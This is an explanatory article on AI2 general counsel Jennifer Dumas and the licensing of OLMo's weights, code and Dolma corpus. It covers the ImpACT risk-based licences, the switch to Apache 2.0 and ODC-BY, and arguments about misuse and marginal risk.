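# Jennifer Dumas and the licensing of OLMo's weights and training data

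## Jennifer Dumas's role and what AI2 released

Jennifer Dumas is the general counsel, or chief lawyer, of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. On 1 February 2024, AI2 released the first models in its OLMo (Open Language Model) family. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and writes by doing so repeatedly. Most developers who publish a language model release little more than the finished model. AI2 also published OLMo's training text, the code, and hundreds of copies of the model saved during training, and it had to decide the terms on which others could use each of these. AI2 credited Dumas and four others with work on licensing and risk for the project.

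### Career and present post

Dumas began as a lawyer in the New York office of Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison. She later led global contracts at Avanade, then served as general counsel of B-Line, a financial services company, according to *Jennifer Dumas*, her speaker biography for SoCal Linux Expo, an open-source software conference. She next joined Chef Software in Seattle, whose product automates the running of computer systems. As Vice President of Legal, she was Chef's principal legal adviser from its first commercial deal through seven years of rapid growth, according to her biography at PLI, which trains practising lawyers.

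Chef built its business on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. For years the company gave away a basic version and sold proprietary add-ons. Linux Magazine's *Chef Goes All Open Source* reported that it later put everything under Apache 2.0, the licence AI2 also chose for OLMo's code and weights. There is no evidence that Dumas had a hand in Chef's change of policy, or that she still worked there when it happened. One can fairly infer only that she had practical experience of open-source licensing before she dealt with it in AI.

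She still appears to be AI2's general counsel. ProPublica, which publishes the tax filings of American nonprofits, lists her under that title among AI2's key employees and officers, and Grantable, a database of grant-making bodies, shows her in the filing for 2024. The most recent source is *Jennifer Dumas*, a speaker page from NACD, an association of company directors, which gives her the same title beside an advertisement for a summit in October 2026. Her biography there is undated, however, and AI2's leadership has changed since the 2024 filing. Chief executive Ali Farhadi left in March 2026, and GeekWire reported that Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, would stand in. Ai2's *About us* page (the institute now writes its name with a small "i") has no entry for a general counsel, so it does not settle whether she still holds the post.

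### The evidence for her part in OLMo

The most specific evidence of Dumas's role is one line in the list of contributions at the end of *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Walsh, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced OLMo. Under "license creation and risk assessment", it names David Atkinson, Jesse Dodge, Jennifer Dumas, Crystal Nam and Will Smith. Atkinson and Nam were legal counsel at AI2, so with Dumas, three of the five were lawyers. Dodge was a researcher who also worked on the training corpus and on evaluation. Smith appears under no other heading. The names are in alphabetical order, so Dumas's position doesn't indicate her share of the work.

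The term "license creation" is also loose, because AI2 did not create Apache 2.0, which the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004. The term better fits the ImpACT licences, a set of risk-based licences that AI2 drew up in 2023, although it may well refer to all the licensing work up to the release.

Dumas is an author of both the OLMo paper and the 2024 paper on Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) on which AI2 trained the first OLMo models. She does not seem to have helped build the corpus. Walsh and colleagues list fourteen people who did, without including her, and AI2's August 2023 announcement of Dolma does not list her among its 24 authors. Her authorship of the Dolma paper more likely reflects legal work.

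She also signed AI2's *Response to Notice of Inquiry and Request for Comments* (2023), which it sent to the US Copyright Office on 30 October 2023, three months before OLMo came out. The office had asked for comments on AI and copyright, and AI2 argued that training on copyrighted text is presumptively fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without consent. The eight signers were Farhadi, the three lawyers, and four others, including Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini, who had both worked on Dolma. The response uses "we" throughout and does not indicate who drafted which part.

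Public sources place Dumas in the group that handled OLMo's licensing and show what she put her name to, but they don't show who argued for what within the group. As general counsel in charge of all legal affairs, she very likely had to approve the terms of this major release, but she may not have proposed them and may have advised against them. AI2 has not published the drafts or internal advice that would settle this.

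One of the five, Atkinson, has since written at length on the subject. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) uses AI2 as a representative example throughout and argues that openness should not excuse developers from copyright law, privacy law or their contracts. He thinks open-source advocates, including AI2, have often put openness ahead of responsible development. Atkinson was in-house counsel at AI2 from June 2023 to January 2025 and worked on related matters, but he states that everything he shares was already public, so the article gives no inside account of the decisions. Given his views, the five cannot be assumed to agree with one another. It is not known whether Atkinson already held these views when OLMo came out, or argued for them at the time.

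Several organisers have speaker biographies for Dumas, but there is no known talk or panel in which she discusses OLMo. A researcher, Lo (2024), gave an invited talk on the project, *Training Data Curation for OLMo*, at a workshop on generative AI and law at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

### The parts of a model and the legal question each one raises

Copyright arises automatically as soon as somebody writes down an original work. From then on other people need permission to copy or adapt it, unless an exception such as fair use applies. A licence is that permission, and a public licence grants it in advance to anyone who accepts the terms. The person granting it can give away only rights that he or she holds. With an ordinary computer program this causes little trouble, since the people who wrote the program, or their employer, usually hold the rights. A language model is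 a bundle of quite different things, and the lawyers had to ask who holds what in each. (The usual word for any one of them, once released, is "artifact".)

The **weights** are the numbers that make up the model, about seven billion of them in the larger of the first OLMo models. With suitable software, they turn a prompt into text. AI2 told the Copyright Office that the training program has an initial model make predictions, compares them with the real text, and adjusts the numbers whenever the model is wrong. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines or train it further. US copyright law protects human authorship, and no person wrote these numbers, so it is unsettled whether weights are protected by any copyright that could be licensed. If they aren't, the terms have to rest on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. The question was still open when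 Open Source Summit Europe (2026) scheduled a panel on whether traditional open-source licences are adequate for models and weights.

Releasing weights also makes misuse harder to control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a request or close an account, but a developer can't do this with a copy that someone has downloaded. The licence is then the main way left to forbid a use.

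A **checkpoint** is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. A long series of them lets researchers watch an ability or a bias develop instead of guessing from the final model. A checkpoint has the same legal status as the final weights. A developer who restricts the final model but not the checkpoints has restricted very little, because a late checkpoint behaves almost like the finished model.

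**Training logs** are the measurements engineers record during training. AI2, for instance, tested OLMo on a set of tasks every 1,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment to the weights. Copyright does not protect facts, so logs are the least legally difficult part of the release. Commercial developers still have reason to withhold them, because competitors could learn from them how to build the model.

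The code is easy to license because people wrote it and open-source licences were developed for this kind of work. The one complication is that a program may use a patented method, so some licences also grant patent rights.

Other people wrote almost all of the **training corpus**, the collection of text from which the model learns. AI2 acknowledged that "much or most" of its training data consists of copyrighted works, and that with over five billion documents it could not find every author and ask permission. AI2's licence for the corpus can cover its own contribution, such as the selection and arrangement of the material, but cannot transfer rights in a blog post someone else wrote. Publishing the corpus also goes further than copying web pages for a developer's own use in training, because it distributes the copies to others, along with any personal details that the filters missed.

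A **fully open release** includes the weights, checkpoints, logs, code and corpus. It raises all the legal questions at once.

### What came out in February 2024

AI2 did not publish everything on the same day. The table gives the order.

| Component | What AI2 published | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Dolma | Summer 2023; again as part of the OLMo release |
| Weights | Models with about 7 billion and 1 billion parameters | 1 February 2024 |
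| Checkpoints | More than 500 for each base model, one every 1,000 steps | 1 February 2024 |
| Code | Programs for training, running and evaluating the models, and for building the corpus | 1 February 2024 |
| Logs | The complete set of metrics recorded during training | By late February 2024 |
| Adapted models | Two 7B versions trained to follow instructions, with their code and data | By late February 2024 |

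The last two rows depend on the late-February version of the paper. Its inventory already includes the metrics and the adapted models, but its conclusion still describes them as future releases. The announcement on AI2's blog, *OLMo*, likewise lists the instruction-tuned models both among its contents and under "coming soon". Evidently somebody updated the lists but not the older sentences. The two inventories also give different numbers of models. The blog post lists four final variants at the 7B size, while Walsh and colleagues list only two in the paper. A model with 65 billion parameters was still in training.

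The main 7B model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, at about four million per step. AI2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or roughly every four billion tokens, which makes nearly six hundred checkpoints.

Dolma changed between its first publication and the OLMo paper. In October 2023 AI2 counted 5.2 billion documents and 3.08 trillion tokens from six sources, most of it web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. The OLMo paper lists 4.4 billion documents and 2.67 trillion tokens from seven sources, the new one being Reddit. The training set was a sample of two trillion tokens, and some models went through part of it a second time. Walsh and colleagues released enough for outsiders to reconstruct the order of the data and the exact contents of every training batch. A researcher can therefore establish what text a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint, and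 an author can, in principle, find out whether AI2 used her book.

This is not possible with Llama 2, which Meta released for commercial use in 2023. Meta supplied the weights and detailed instructions for adapting them but did not release the training data. If such a model does well on an exam, an outsider with only the weights has no direct way to check whether it learned the subject or had the questions and answers in its training text. Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* reported on the day of the release that AI2 gave this kind of check as one example of what the extra material is good for. In Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*, the licensing specialist Heather Meeker also separates models with open weights from truly open ones, and considers the distinction important for anyone advising a company on using them.

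Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that other projects had been as open before AI2. Pythia and BLOOM had already published training code, checkpoints and data, and LLM360 was pursuing similar aims. Other developers had released less. Mistral had published weights and a brief report, MosaicML had described the make-up of its data without releasing it, and Falcon's makers had released part of theirs. AI2's release was new mostly because its model was stronger than those of the earlier open projects. Across eight standard tests, OLMo 7B averaged 69.3, against 70.5 for the Llama 2 model of the same size and 63.0 for Pythia's.

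AI2 released the code, weights and checkpoints under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets users change, resell and redistribute the material on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notices. That licence did not cover the Dolma corpus, which AI2 had published the summer before under one of its own ImpACT licences, with many more conditions.

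## The ImpACT licences: terms set by risk

AI2 planned to use the ImpACT licences first for OLMo. The name comes from the institute's four stated values: impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. In its August newsletter, AI2 (2023) argued that regulation could help prevent harmful uses of AI but would take time, and presented the licences as something developers could use in the meantime.

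Dumas led the project. The idea came from AI2 researcher Alvaro Herrasti, who proposed a "software license for the common good" at the institute's 2022 hackathon, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*. Dumas's remarks in that article are the main record of her views on licensing. For her, the innovation was "the safety measures and decision points" that the team had built into the development process.

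### Rating the artifact

The terms of an ImpACT licence depend on how much harm somebody could do with the artifact, whereas lawyers usually write a licence for a type of thing, such as software, text or a database. For example, somebody could do much more harm with a dataset of health data than with one of public data. Dumas told GeekWire that the team had "sort of flipped how we thought about it". She thought the "license-by-risk philosophy" could work beyond OLMo, "possibly even outside of AI".

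A group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists at AI2 rated each artifact low, medium or high risk. AI2 kept code outside the scheme, under ordinary open-source licences. Its public summary of the licences did not include criteria for the three ratings. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) includes a data sheet that records the dataset's medium rating without giving reasons. Outsiders therefore could not easily predict or dispute AI2's rating of a new dataset.

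Dumas accepted that such ratings depend on values others may not share. She said she would "love for somebody to take this license and modify it", using "their own value judgments". AI2 planned to publish templates for this purpose.

The rating mostly decides what a user may pass on to others, as AI2 set out in its summary:

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the artifact and build derivatives privately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
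| Pass on the original | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
| Pass on derivatives | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | No |
| Complete a Derivative Impact Report | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Obey the use-based restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the ImpACT licences, "passing on" includes letting outsiders use a model over the internet, so a company that built a chatbot from a high-risk artifact could not offer it to the public, even if the model never left the company's servers.

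### What users had to accept

The medium-risk licence matters most for OLMo because it covered Dolma. A user of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, reproduced version 1.0 in full: maike8888, in *hongxi*, a proposed edit to Dolma's files. It forbids six groups of uses:

- military weapons and nuclear weapons technology
- military surveillance, including research on it
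- generating or spreading content without a clear statement that a machine wrote it
- real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement
- fully automated decisions with no human involved
- predictive systems in justice, policing, immigration or asylum, such as software that predicts who will commit a crime

AI2 also "expects" users not to commit academic dishonesty, but lists this separately from the prohibitions. Anyone who passes on a derivative must put the same restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the next user, who must do the same.

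A Derivative Impact Report is a short form about a derivative and its intended use. The developer completes it before releasing the derivative and posts it where anyone can read it without paying or registering. AI2 wanted developers to be candid, so a licensee who sues another developer over something in that developer's report immediately loses the licence. This deters only people who have accepted an ImpACT licence, so it is narrower than the liability exemption GeekWire called it. A newspaper that had never downloaded anything from AI2 could still read a report, find its articles among the training data and sue.

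If a user materially breaks the terms, AI2 can give written notice, and the user then has 30 days to fix the breach. If the user does not, AI2 may end the licence, and the user must then delete the artifact and stop using anything built from it. If the breach involves a forbidden use, AI2 may also publish a notice naming the violator.

Users own the derivatives they make under the medium-risk licence, but version 1.0 requires anyone who uses or distributes a derivative in breach of the terms to transfer ownership of it to AI2. AI2's later *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) leaves ownership with the user and has no such clause. Under the *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024), AI2 keeps all rights in whatever the user builds.

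### A worked example

Suppose a university lab downloaded Dolma in September 2023 and trained a language model on it. The lab wants to publish the model and put a copy of the data on its own server so others can check the results.

To get the data, somebody at the lab filled in a form on the Hugging Face page for AI2's *Dolma* with their name, affiliation, location, email address and intended use, and ticked a box to accept the medium-risk licence. Access followed automatically, so the form did not screen anyone, although Soldaini and colleagues wrote that AI2 restricted who had access to the data. The form was useful mainly as evidence of who had agreed to the contract.

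The lab cannot re-host the data unmodified under this licence, but it can publish a modified version, such as one with the weaker documents filtered out, as long as it describes the changes and passes on the restrictions. The licence counts any modification as a derivative, so on a literal reading the lab could delete one web page and post the rest. A clause against circumventing the licence is presumably meant to prevent this.

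The lab may publish the model, but AI2 treats a model trained on any part of its data as a derivative. The lab must therefore complete and post an impact report, explain how it used Dolma, and include AI2's attribution notice and a copy of the medium-risk licence. It must also bind its users to the list of forbidden uses, so it can't simply release the model under Apache 2.0, which has no such list.

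It is doubtful, however, that the contract covers as much as AI2's summary does. The licence defines a derivative as something based on the artifact "within the meaning of applicable U.S. copyright laws", and it is unsettled whether a model is a derivative of its training text in that sense. The lab could argue that its model is not a derivative, so it need not report to AI2 or restrict the model's users. Contesting this in court would have been awkward for AI2, which would have had to make much the same claim about Dolma that authors suing AI developers have made about their books. Even if the lab won, it could not use Dolma to train a model for a forbidden purpose.

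AI2 later moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a permissive database licence under which the lab has far fewer obligations and doesn't have to file an impact report. Open Data Commons, which publishes the licence, summarises it as freedom to share, adapt and produce works from a database in return for attribution. The lab can re-host the corpus if it keeps the copy under ODC-BY and leaves the notices intact. It can release the model under Apache 2.0 or any other licence, with a line crediting Dolma. ODC-BY's drafters had in mind works such as text and images, so a model may not need the credit, but adding it is easy.

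ODC-BY also prohibits further restrictions on the rights it grants. A lab that objected to military surveillance could therefore no longer attach AI2's old ban to its copy of the data, though it could still attach one to its model.

### The case for use restrictions, and the trouble with enforcing them

Other developers had published models with lists of forbidden uses before AI2 did. Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL, or responsible AI licence, as one that restricts certain uses and requires anyone who redistributes the material to impose at least the same restrictions. The low- and medium-risk ImpACT licences meet this definition. AI2 added the risk rating, the impact reports and the threat of a public notice.

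Restrictions can also serve a company's commercial interests. Meta's Llama licence limits commercial use above certain user thresholds and forbids using Llama to train competing models, as TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reported. None of the restrictions AI2 lists protects the institute from competitors.

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) argued in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that such licences in general could turn non-binding ethical guidelines into terms that a court can enforce. This is most plausible for users with something to lose. A large company's lawyers will read the licence before its engineers download anything, and a university would not want AI2's website to list it as a violator.

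It is much less plausible for someone who intends harm. AI2 can't see what people do with a copy on their own machines, so it would usually have to rely on someone else to report misuse. It would then have to show that the person had accepted the licence, which is hard if they got the copy from somebody who had removed the terms. The ban on re-hosting Dolma made such copies somewhat less likely by keeping AI2's own page, with its form, as the authorised source.

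In version 2.0 of the low- and high-risk licences, the user and AI2 acknowledge that it "may be impossible to measure money damages" for a breach. This is realistic, because a nonprofit that gives a dataset away loses no sales when someone misuses it. The licences therefore provide for court orders to stop the use. Such an order could work against an American company but would do little against an anonymous propagandist or a foreign army.

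Another weakness of Dolma's licence was that people could get much of the data without accepting it. Two of the corpus's six sources, the web collection C4 and the academic collection peS2o, were already available under ODC-BY. Most of the other sources were public, and AI2 had published the software for building the corpus. A well-equipped group could have assembled something close to Dolma without agreeing to AI2's terms.

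The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argues that use restrictions are not effective, and lists enforcement and the spread of different licences among the unresolved issues. Dumas hoped that others would modify the ImpACT licences, which would have added to that spread. Each group that added its own values would have created another contract for users to study, and a developer combining several datasets might have had to obey several different lists of restrictions. TechTarget describes custom licences as a direct compliance risk for companies' legal teams.

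Some developers have since given up restrictions of this kind. TechTarget reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, restricted its early models in this way but released newer ones under the permissive MIT licence. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning project, has promoted OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models, arguing that most model-specific licences are too complex, too restrictive or legally ambiguous.

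On this evidence, the ImpACT restrictions offered weak protection against deliberate misuse, and most of the burden fell on conscientious researchers. They did at least make public what AI2 considered unacceptable and give it grounds to act if a reputable organisation ignored them.

### How AI2 moved away from the scheme

In August 2023, Soldaini and colleagues still wrote in Dolma's data sheet that their filters and the licence's limits on use reduced the risk of harm to people in the data. They also wrote that the licence prohibited uses "that might be deemed discriminatory". This overstated its terms, because the list of prohibited uses in version 1.0 includes predictive policing and some biometric identification but no general ban on discrimination.

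Later that year, AI2's chief executive, Farhadi, wrote in a statement to a Senate forum on AI, transparency and copyright that AI2 released open models and datasets under the ImpACT licence "when possible". The statement is undated, but it mentions the "recent" executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, so Farhadi must have completed it on or after that date. "When possible" allowed for exceptions, and OLMo soon became one, although nothing in the statement suggests that it would.

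AI2 continued to revise the licences, and version 2.0 took effect on 8 January 2024. Its low- and high-risk texts are less strict in several ways than version 1.0 of the medium-risk licence. The earlier text let AI2 change the terms for existing users by posting an update, whereas under version 2.0 people keep the terms they accepted when they obtained the artifact. The new texts also allow fully automated decisions if the user takes suitable precautions. The low-risk licence lets developers give AI2 the information about a derivative in writing instead of completing the form. Some of these differences may reflect the risk level rather than the revision, but all three licences shared the same list of forbidden uses, so the change on automated decisions very probably applied to all of them.

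Just over three weeks later, on 1 February, AI2 released OLMo's weights under Apache 2.0, with no limits on how people could use them. Given the timing, AI2 probably hadn't been planning for long to abandon ImpACT altogether. It may have decided late on OLMo's licence, or meant to keep the ImpACT licences for data and other models.

Dolma stayed under the medium-risk licence, as Wolfe noted in *Dolma, OLMo, and the Future of Open-Source LLMs*. By AI2's own definition, OLMo was a derivative of Dolma, and any outsider who trained a similar model had to pass on Dolma's use restrictions. For about ten weeks, AI2 offered OLMo without them. This broke no rule, because a licence doesn't bind the party that grants it, but it made the restrictions on other people's models hard to justify.

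AI2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY on 15 April 2024. In *Making a switch* (2024), AI2 explained that researchers had used the corpus in ways it had not expected. Some had tried to predict what data closed models were trained on, while others had trained multilingual models or tested cheaper training methods. Their feedback had persuaded AI2 that such work needed "a more flexible license". AI2 added that it had already used ODC-BY for several other datasets. In its May newsletter (2024), it again told users that the change would make their work easier.

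None of the three uses was forbidden, so the obstacle must have been the other conditions, such as the ban on re-hosting, the required reports and the duty to pass on restrictions. AI2 mentioned no breach of the licence or difficulty in enforcing it, and reaffirmed its commitment to responsible development. The post appeared under the institute's name alone, so it is not evidence of what Dumas thought of the change.

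AI2 also let people who had downloaded Dolma under ImpACT treat their copies as ODC-BY, and let those who had put the ImpACT restrictions on their own derivatives remove them. A participant in an Open Source Initiative forum discussion, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, thought that OLMo probably met the organisation's definition of open-source AI now that Dolma was under the new licence. AI2's *dolma* page still listed ODC-BY in July 2026.

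AI2 kept the ImpACT licences on some artifacts after the switch. In July 2024, three months later, one AI2 model on Hugging Face was still available only to people who accepted the medium-risk licence. In January 2025, the low-risk licence still covered most of Paloma, a collection of texts for testing language models, on Hugging Face, and another AI2 dataset there carried the same licence. AI2 may have changed those terms since, so it is uncertain whether any of its artifacts remain under ImpACT at the end of 2026.

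## Apache 2.0 for the weights and code, and the argument about misuse

AI2 released OLMo's weights and code under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. It defended this choice in the OLMo paper, which Dumas co-authored, partly by arguing that stricter terms would do little to prevent misuse.

### What the licence grants and requires

Apache 2.0 lets anyone copy, change, publish and sell a work, anywhere in the world, without paying a fee. The permission is irrevocable, so AI2 can't later withdraw it for the first OLMo models or add a ban on certain uses. It also covers any of the contributors' patents that using their work would otherwise infringe. A user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses the patent permission.

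Apache 2.0's conditions apply only to people who pass on copies. These people must include the licence text, mark the files they have changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. An insurance company could train OLMo further on its own records and sell the result under a restrictive licence. If it only let customers use the model online, from its own servers, it would not be passing on a copy, so it would not have to credit AI2. Under the ImpACT licences, online access counted as distribution.

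*Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld et al., 2024), which lists Dumas among its authors, placed no limit on commercial use and expressly allowed people to train other AI systems on OLMo's output. On the day of the release, Nathan Lambert, an AI2 researcher on the project, gave an example in his newsletter, Interconnects, of how restrictive other developers' terms could be. By his reading, a developer who borrowed only Llama's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, would have to use Meta's Llama 2 licence for the new model.

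To turn OLMo into an assistant, AI2 also used training data that came partly from other language models, along with preference scores that a GPT model had generated.

### Liability to users and to everyone else

Under Apache 2.0, the work comes "as is", with no promise that it is accurate, fit for any purpose or free of other people's rights. Users must decide whether their use is appropriate. The licence also excludes contributors' liability "to You", meaning the licensee, for almost any loss. The exclusion does not apply where the law requires liability, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts, or where a contributor has agreed otherwise in writing.

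Suppose a clinic builds an advice service on OLMo, the model recommends a dangerous dose, and a patient is injured. If the clinic sued AI2 for its losses, these clauses would probably defeat the claim. The patient, however, never accepted the licence, so AI2 could not use its terms against her. She could sue the clinic and, in principle, AI2 for negligence or product liability. Her case against AI2 would be hard to prove, because the institute gave away a general-purpose model and knew nothing of the clinic's service.

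Apache 2.0 also doesn't require the clinic to pay AI2's costs if the patient sues. People who use AI2's own websites and online tools, however, agree under its *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2024) to cover the institute's losses from claims related to their use. The terms also limit AI2's total liability to a user to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months. On paper, AI2 therefore has more protection against someone who types a question into its website than against a company that downloads the weights and builds a product.

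The doubt about whether copyright protects weights also affects Apache 2.0, which defines the thing it licenses as a "work of authorship". If a court decided that OLMo's weights had no author, users would not need AI2's copyright permission, and AI2 could not use copyright to make them keep its notices. The liability clauses might be weaker too, because a user who needs no permission has less reason to accept the licence's terms. AI2 would lose little else, since it had already given away nearly every right. A licensor that restricted use would lose much more, because it could enforce those restrictions only through contract. This is a practical reason to prefer a permissive licence, although AI2 did not give it as one.

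### AI2's argument, and how it changed

Across the versions of the paper, Groeneveld and colleagues made four main claims:

- Permissive terms serve science, because researchers can use the material flexibly.
- The risk of misuse is relatively low, because the models are mainly scientific artifacts and have not been adapted as chatbots.
- Comparable models are already available on permissive terms, so a stricter licence "would not remove the overall risk in the field".
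- Openness will also speed up work on understanding and reducing harm.

The claim about chatbots was in the licence section of the first version, dated 1 February 2024, and soon became untrue. In late February AI2 revised the paper and listed OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, among its releases, but left the claim in place.

In the June 2024 version, Groeneveld and colleagues described training OLMo to be "a general chat assistant". They dropped the claim that nobody had adapted the models as chatbots, and the conclusion they had drawn from it that the risk was low. In their ethics statement, they conceded that people might use the models "in unintended ways that cause harm". They still listed "safety measures" among the things they hoped to add to OLMo. But they kept the point about comparable models and still thought that being more open was the best option.

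They did not explain the revision, which may have been just a correction. But it removed the only reason specific to OLMo, leaving an argument that any developer could make about a model no stronger than its rivals.

### Does science need terms this permissive?

There is a good case that research benefits from weights nobody can withdraw. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that a finding about ChatGPT may hold only until OpenAI changes the product. A lab with its own copy of OLMo can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, and AI2 cannot make it stop because the licence is irrevocable.

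The June ethics statement also cites an environmental benefit, because people who build on OLMo need not train a similar model from scratch. Groeneveld and colleagues estimated that training their 7B models took 239 megawatt-hours of electricity and released about 70 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They called these figures lower bounds because they left out debugging and trial runs. The savings depend on how many people would otherwise have trained their own model.

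But most of these benefits come from releasing the model, and AI2 could have had them under a less permissive licence. Researchers can study how a model learns without permission to sell it or use it for predictive policing. The best counterargument is that research and commerce are hard to separate. AI2 trained OLMo with help from AMD and Databricks, and a company's scientists may not know in advance whether an experiment will lead to a product. That is a strong reason not to ban commercial use, but a much weaker one to drop a short list of forbidden uses that hardly any researcher would want. Such a list can still complicate sharing, because anyone who passes on the model must pass on the list too.

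### What the toxicity tests show

Groeneveld and colleagues tested OLMo on ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to make a model produce hateful text about particular groups. They used 500 prompts per group, and a separate program trained to detect toxic language judged each response. The table gives the results for OLMo and two rival chat models of the same size.

| Model | Responses judged toxic |
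|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, base model | 81.4% |
| OLMo 7B after training on instructions | 14.4% |
| OLMo 7B after further training on preferred answers | 1.7% |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 70.7% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% |

The base model's figure is not the rate an ordinary user would see, because a base model continues whatever text it receives and these prompts were already hateful. The test also covers only one kind of harm, which people can easily do without a language model.

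Even so, the results are evidence against treating a model as low-risk just because nobody has made it into a chatbot. On these prompts, the unadapted OLMo almost always produced toxic text, and tuning nearly eliminated it. Adapting a model may still widen misuse, because a chatbot is easier for the public to use.

AI2 released the weights of both the base model and the tuned model under Apache 2.0. Someone who wants hateful text can download the base model or train the tuned one on hateful examples. AI2's tuning therefore mainly protects people who use the tuned model as it is, and does little to stop someone determined to misuse the models.

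### The argument from other people's models

AI2's point about comparable models is an informal argument about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst identifies a specific threat, assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and then looks for evidence that open weights make it worse. They concluded that existing research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk for several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

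On this approach, the first OLMo looks fairly harmless. Falcon 7B and MPT-7B were already available under Apache 2.0, and they averaged 70.3 and 69.8 on eight standard tests, compared with OLMo's 69.3. Those tests cover common sense and basic science, so they are only a rough guide to how useful a model would be in an attack. Falcon's chat model, under the same licence, was also far more likely than OLMo's to produce toxic text. It is hard to think of a misuse that was possible with the first OLMo but not with these models.

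Still, AI2's claim, as worded, doesn't fully support its conclusion, because a stricter licence could reduce the overall risk without removing it. To justify having no restrictions at all, AI2 would need to show that the reduction was too small to outweigh the burden on legitimate users. It may well have been. For example, a ban in OLMo's licence might stop a law-abiding software vendor from using OLMo to predict who will commit crimes, but the vendor could easily switch to Falcon.

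But Falcon's developer could say the same about OLMo. Each developer can be right that its own restrictions would achieve nothing, even though restrictions adopted by all of them might achieve something. In 2023 AI2 had planned a partial solution, templates that would let others adopt the ImpACT licences. Shared terms would have left the law-abiding vendor with fewer alternatives, though AI2 could not have forced anyone to adopt them.

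A related criticism of marginal risk is that each released model becomes the baseline for judging the next. Each may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking reckless. A release also can't be undone if someone discovers a dangerous use a year later. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that for some highly capable models the risks of open release may come to outweigh the benefits. They proposed other ways to obtain some of the same benefits, such as giving selected researchers access.

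However, these criticisms are mostly about whether to publish weights, and AI2 had already decided to publish them when it was choosing a licence. The choice of licence makes almost no difference to people who mean harm and ignore its terms. If a model were dangerous enough that such people were a serious concern, the sensible response would be to withhold the weights rather than rely on an ImpACT licence.

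The claim that openness helps reduce harm is also mainly an argument for release. Outsiders can compare OLMo before and after tuning, look for the training text behind a bad answer, and test a fix on the same weights. Lambert hoped such work would show in what ways open models were safer than closed ones and where the usual worries about them were justified. But attackers can study the weights too, and a fix protects only the people who install it. For a 7B model in 2024, with so many similar models available, release very probably helped researchers more than attackers, but one cannot assume the same for every later model.

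### OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the 2026 release

AI2 kept the licence as the models improved. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that AI2 released Olmo 3 under Apache 2.0, like the other Olmo models, which would include OLMo 2. In its December 2025 newsletter, AI2 described OLMo 2 32B, released that March, as the first fully open model to outperform OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

Olmo 3 followed in November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with every stage, checkpoint and data point behind them. In March 2026 AI2 added Olmo Hybrid, a 7B family with a different design, which matched Olmo 3 on a common test of general knowledge after training on 49% fewer tokens. AI2's Hugging Face page for the model, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, again lists the licence as Apache 2.0.

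AI2 now states on the page for *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, an updated Olmo 3 model, that the model is "intended for research and educational use" in accordance with the institute's Responsible Use Guidelines. The page for Olmo Hybrid also describes that model as intended for research and education.

The sentence on the model page probably does not restrict anyone who downloads the weights. Apache 2.0 permits commercial use, and a statement of what the developer intends is not a condition of the licence. The guidelines are legally binding on AI2's own online services, because users accept them as part of the terms, and AI2 can suspend a user without notice for breaking them. A company that runs Olmo 3 on its own servers has not accepted those terms. AI2 has kept binding rules where it can enforce them and relies on guidance elsewhere. This is realistic, but a company's lawyer could easily be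 unsure what the sentence is meant to do.

The description also fits badly with how AI2 promoted the model. GeekWire reported that AI2 had presented earlier versions mainly as scientific tools, but presented Olmo 3 as suitable for real-world use, including commercial applications. Noah Smith, AI2's senior director of language research, told VentureBeat that many customers, from regulated companies to research institutions, wanted assurance about what went into a model's training. AI2 could no longer argue that its models were not products and were therefore unlikely to be misused.

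The models are also far more capable. The table shows some of the results AI2 published for its instruction-tuned 32B models and for a rival from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. Higher scores are better.

| Test | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.9 | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 10.6 | 54.7 | 70.2 |
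| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 36.4 | 48.6 | 61.4 |
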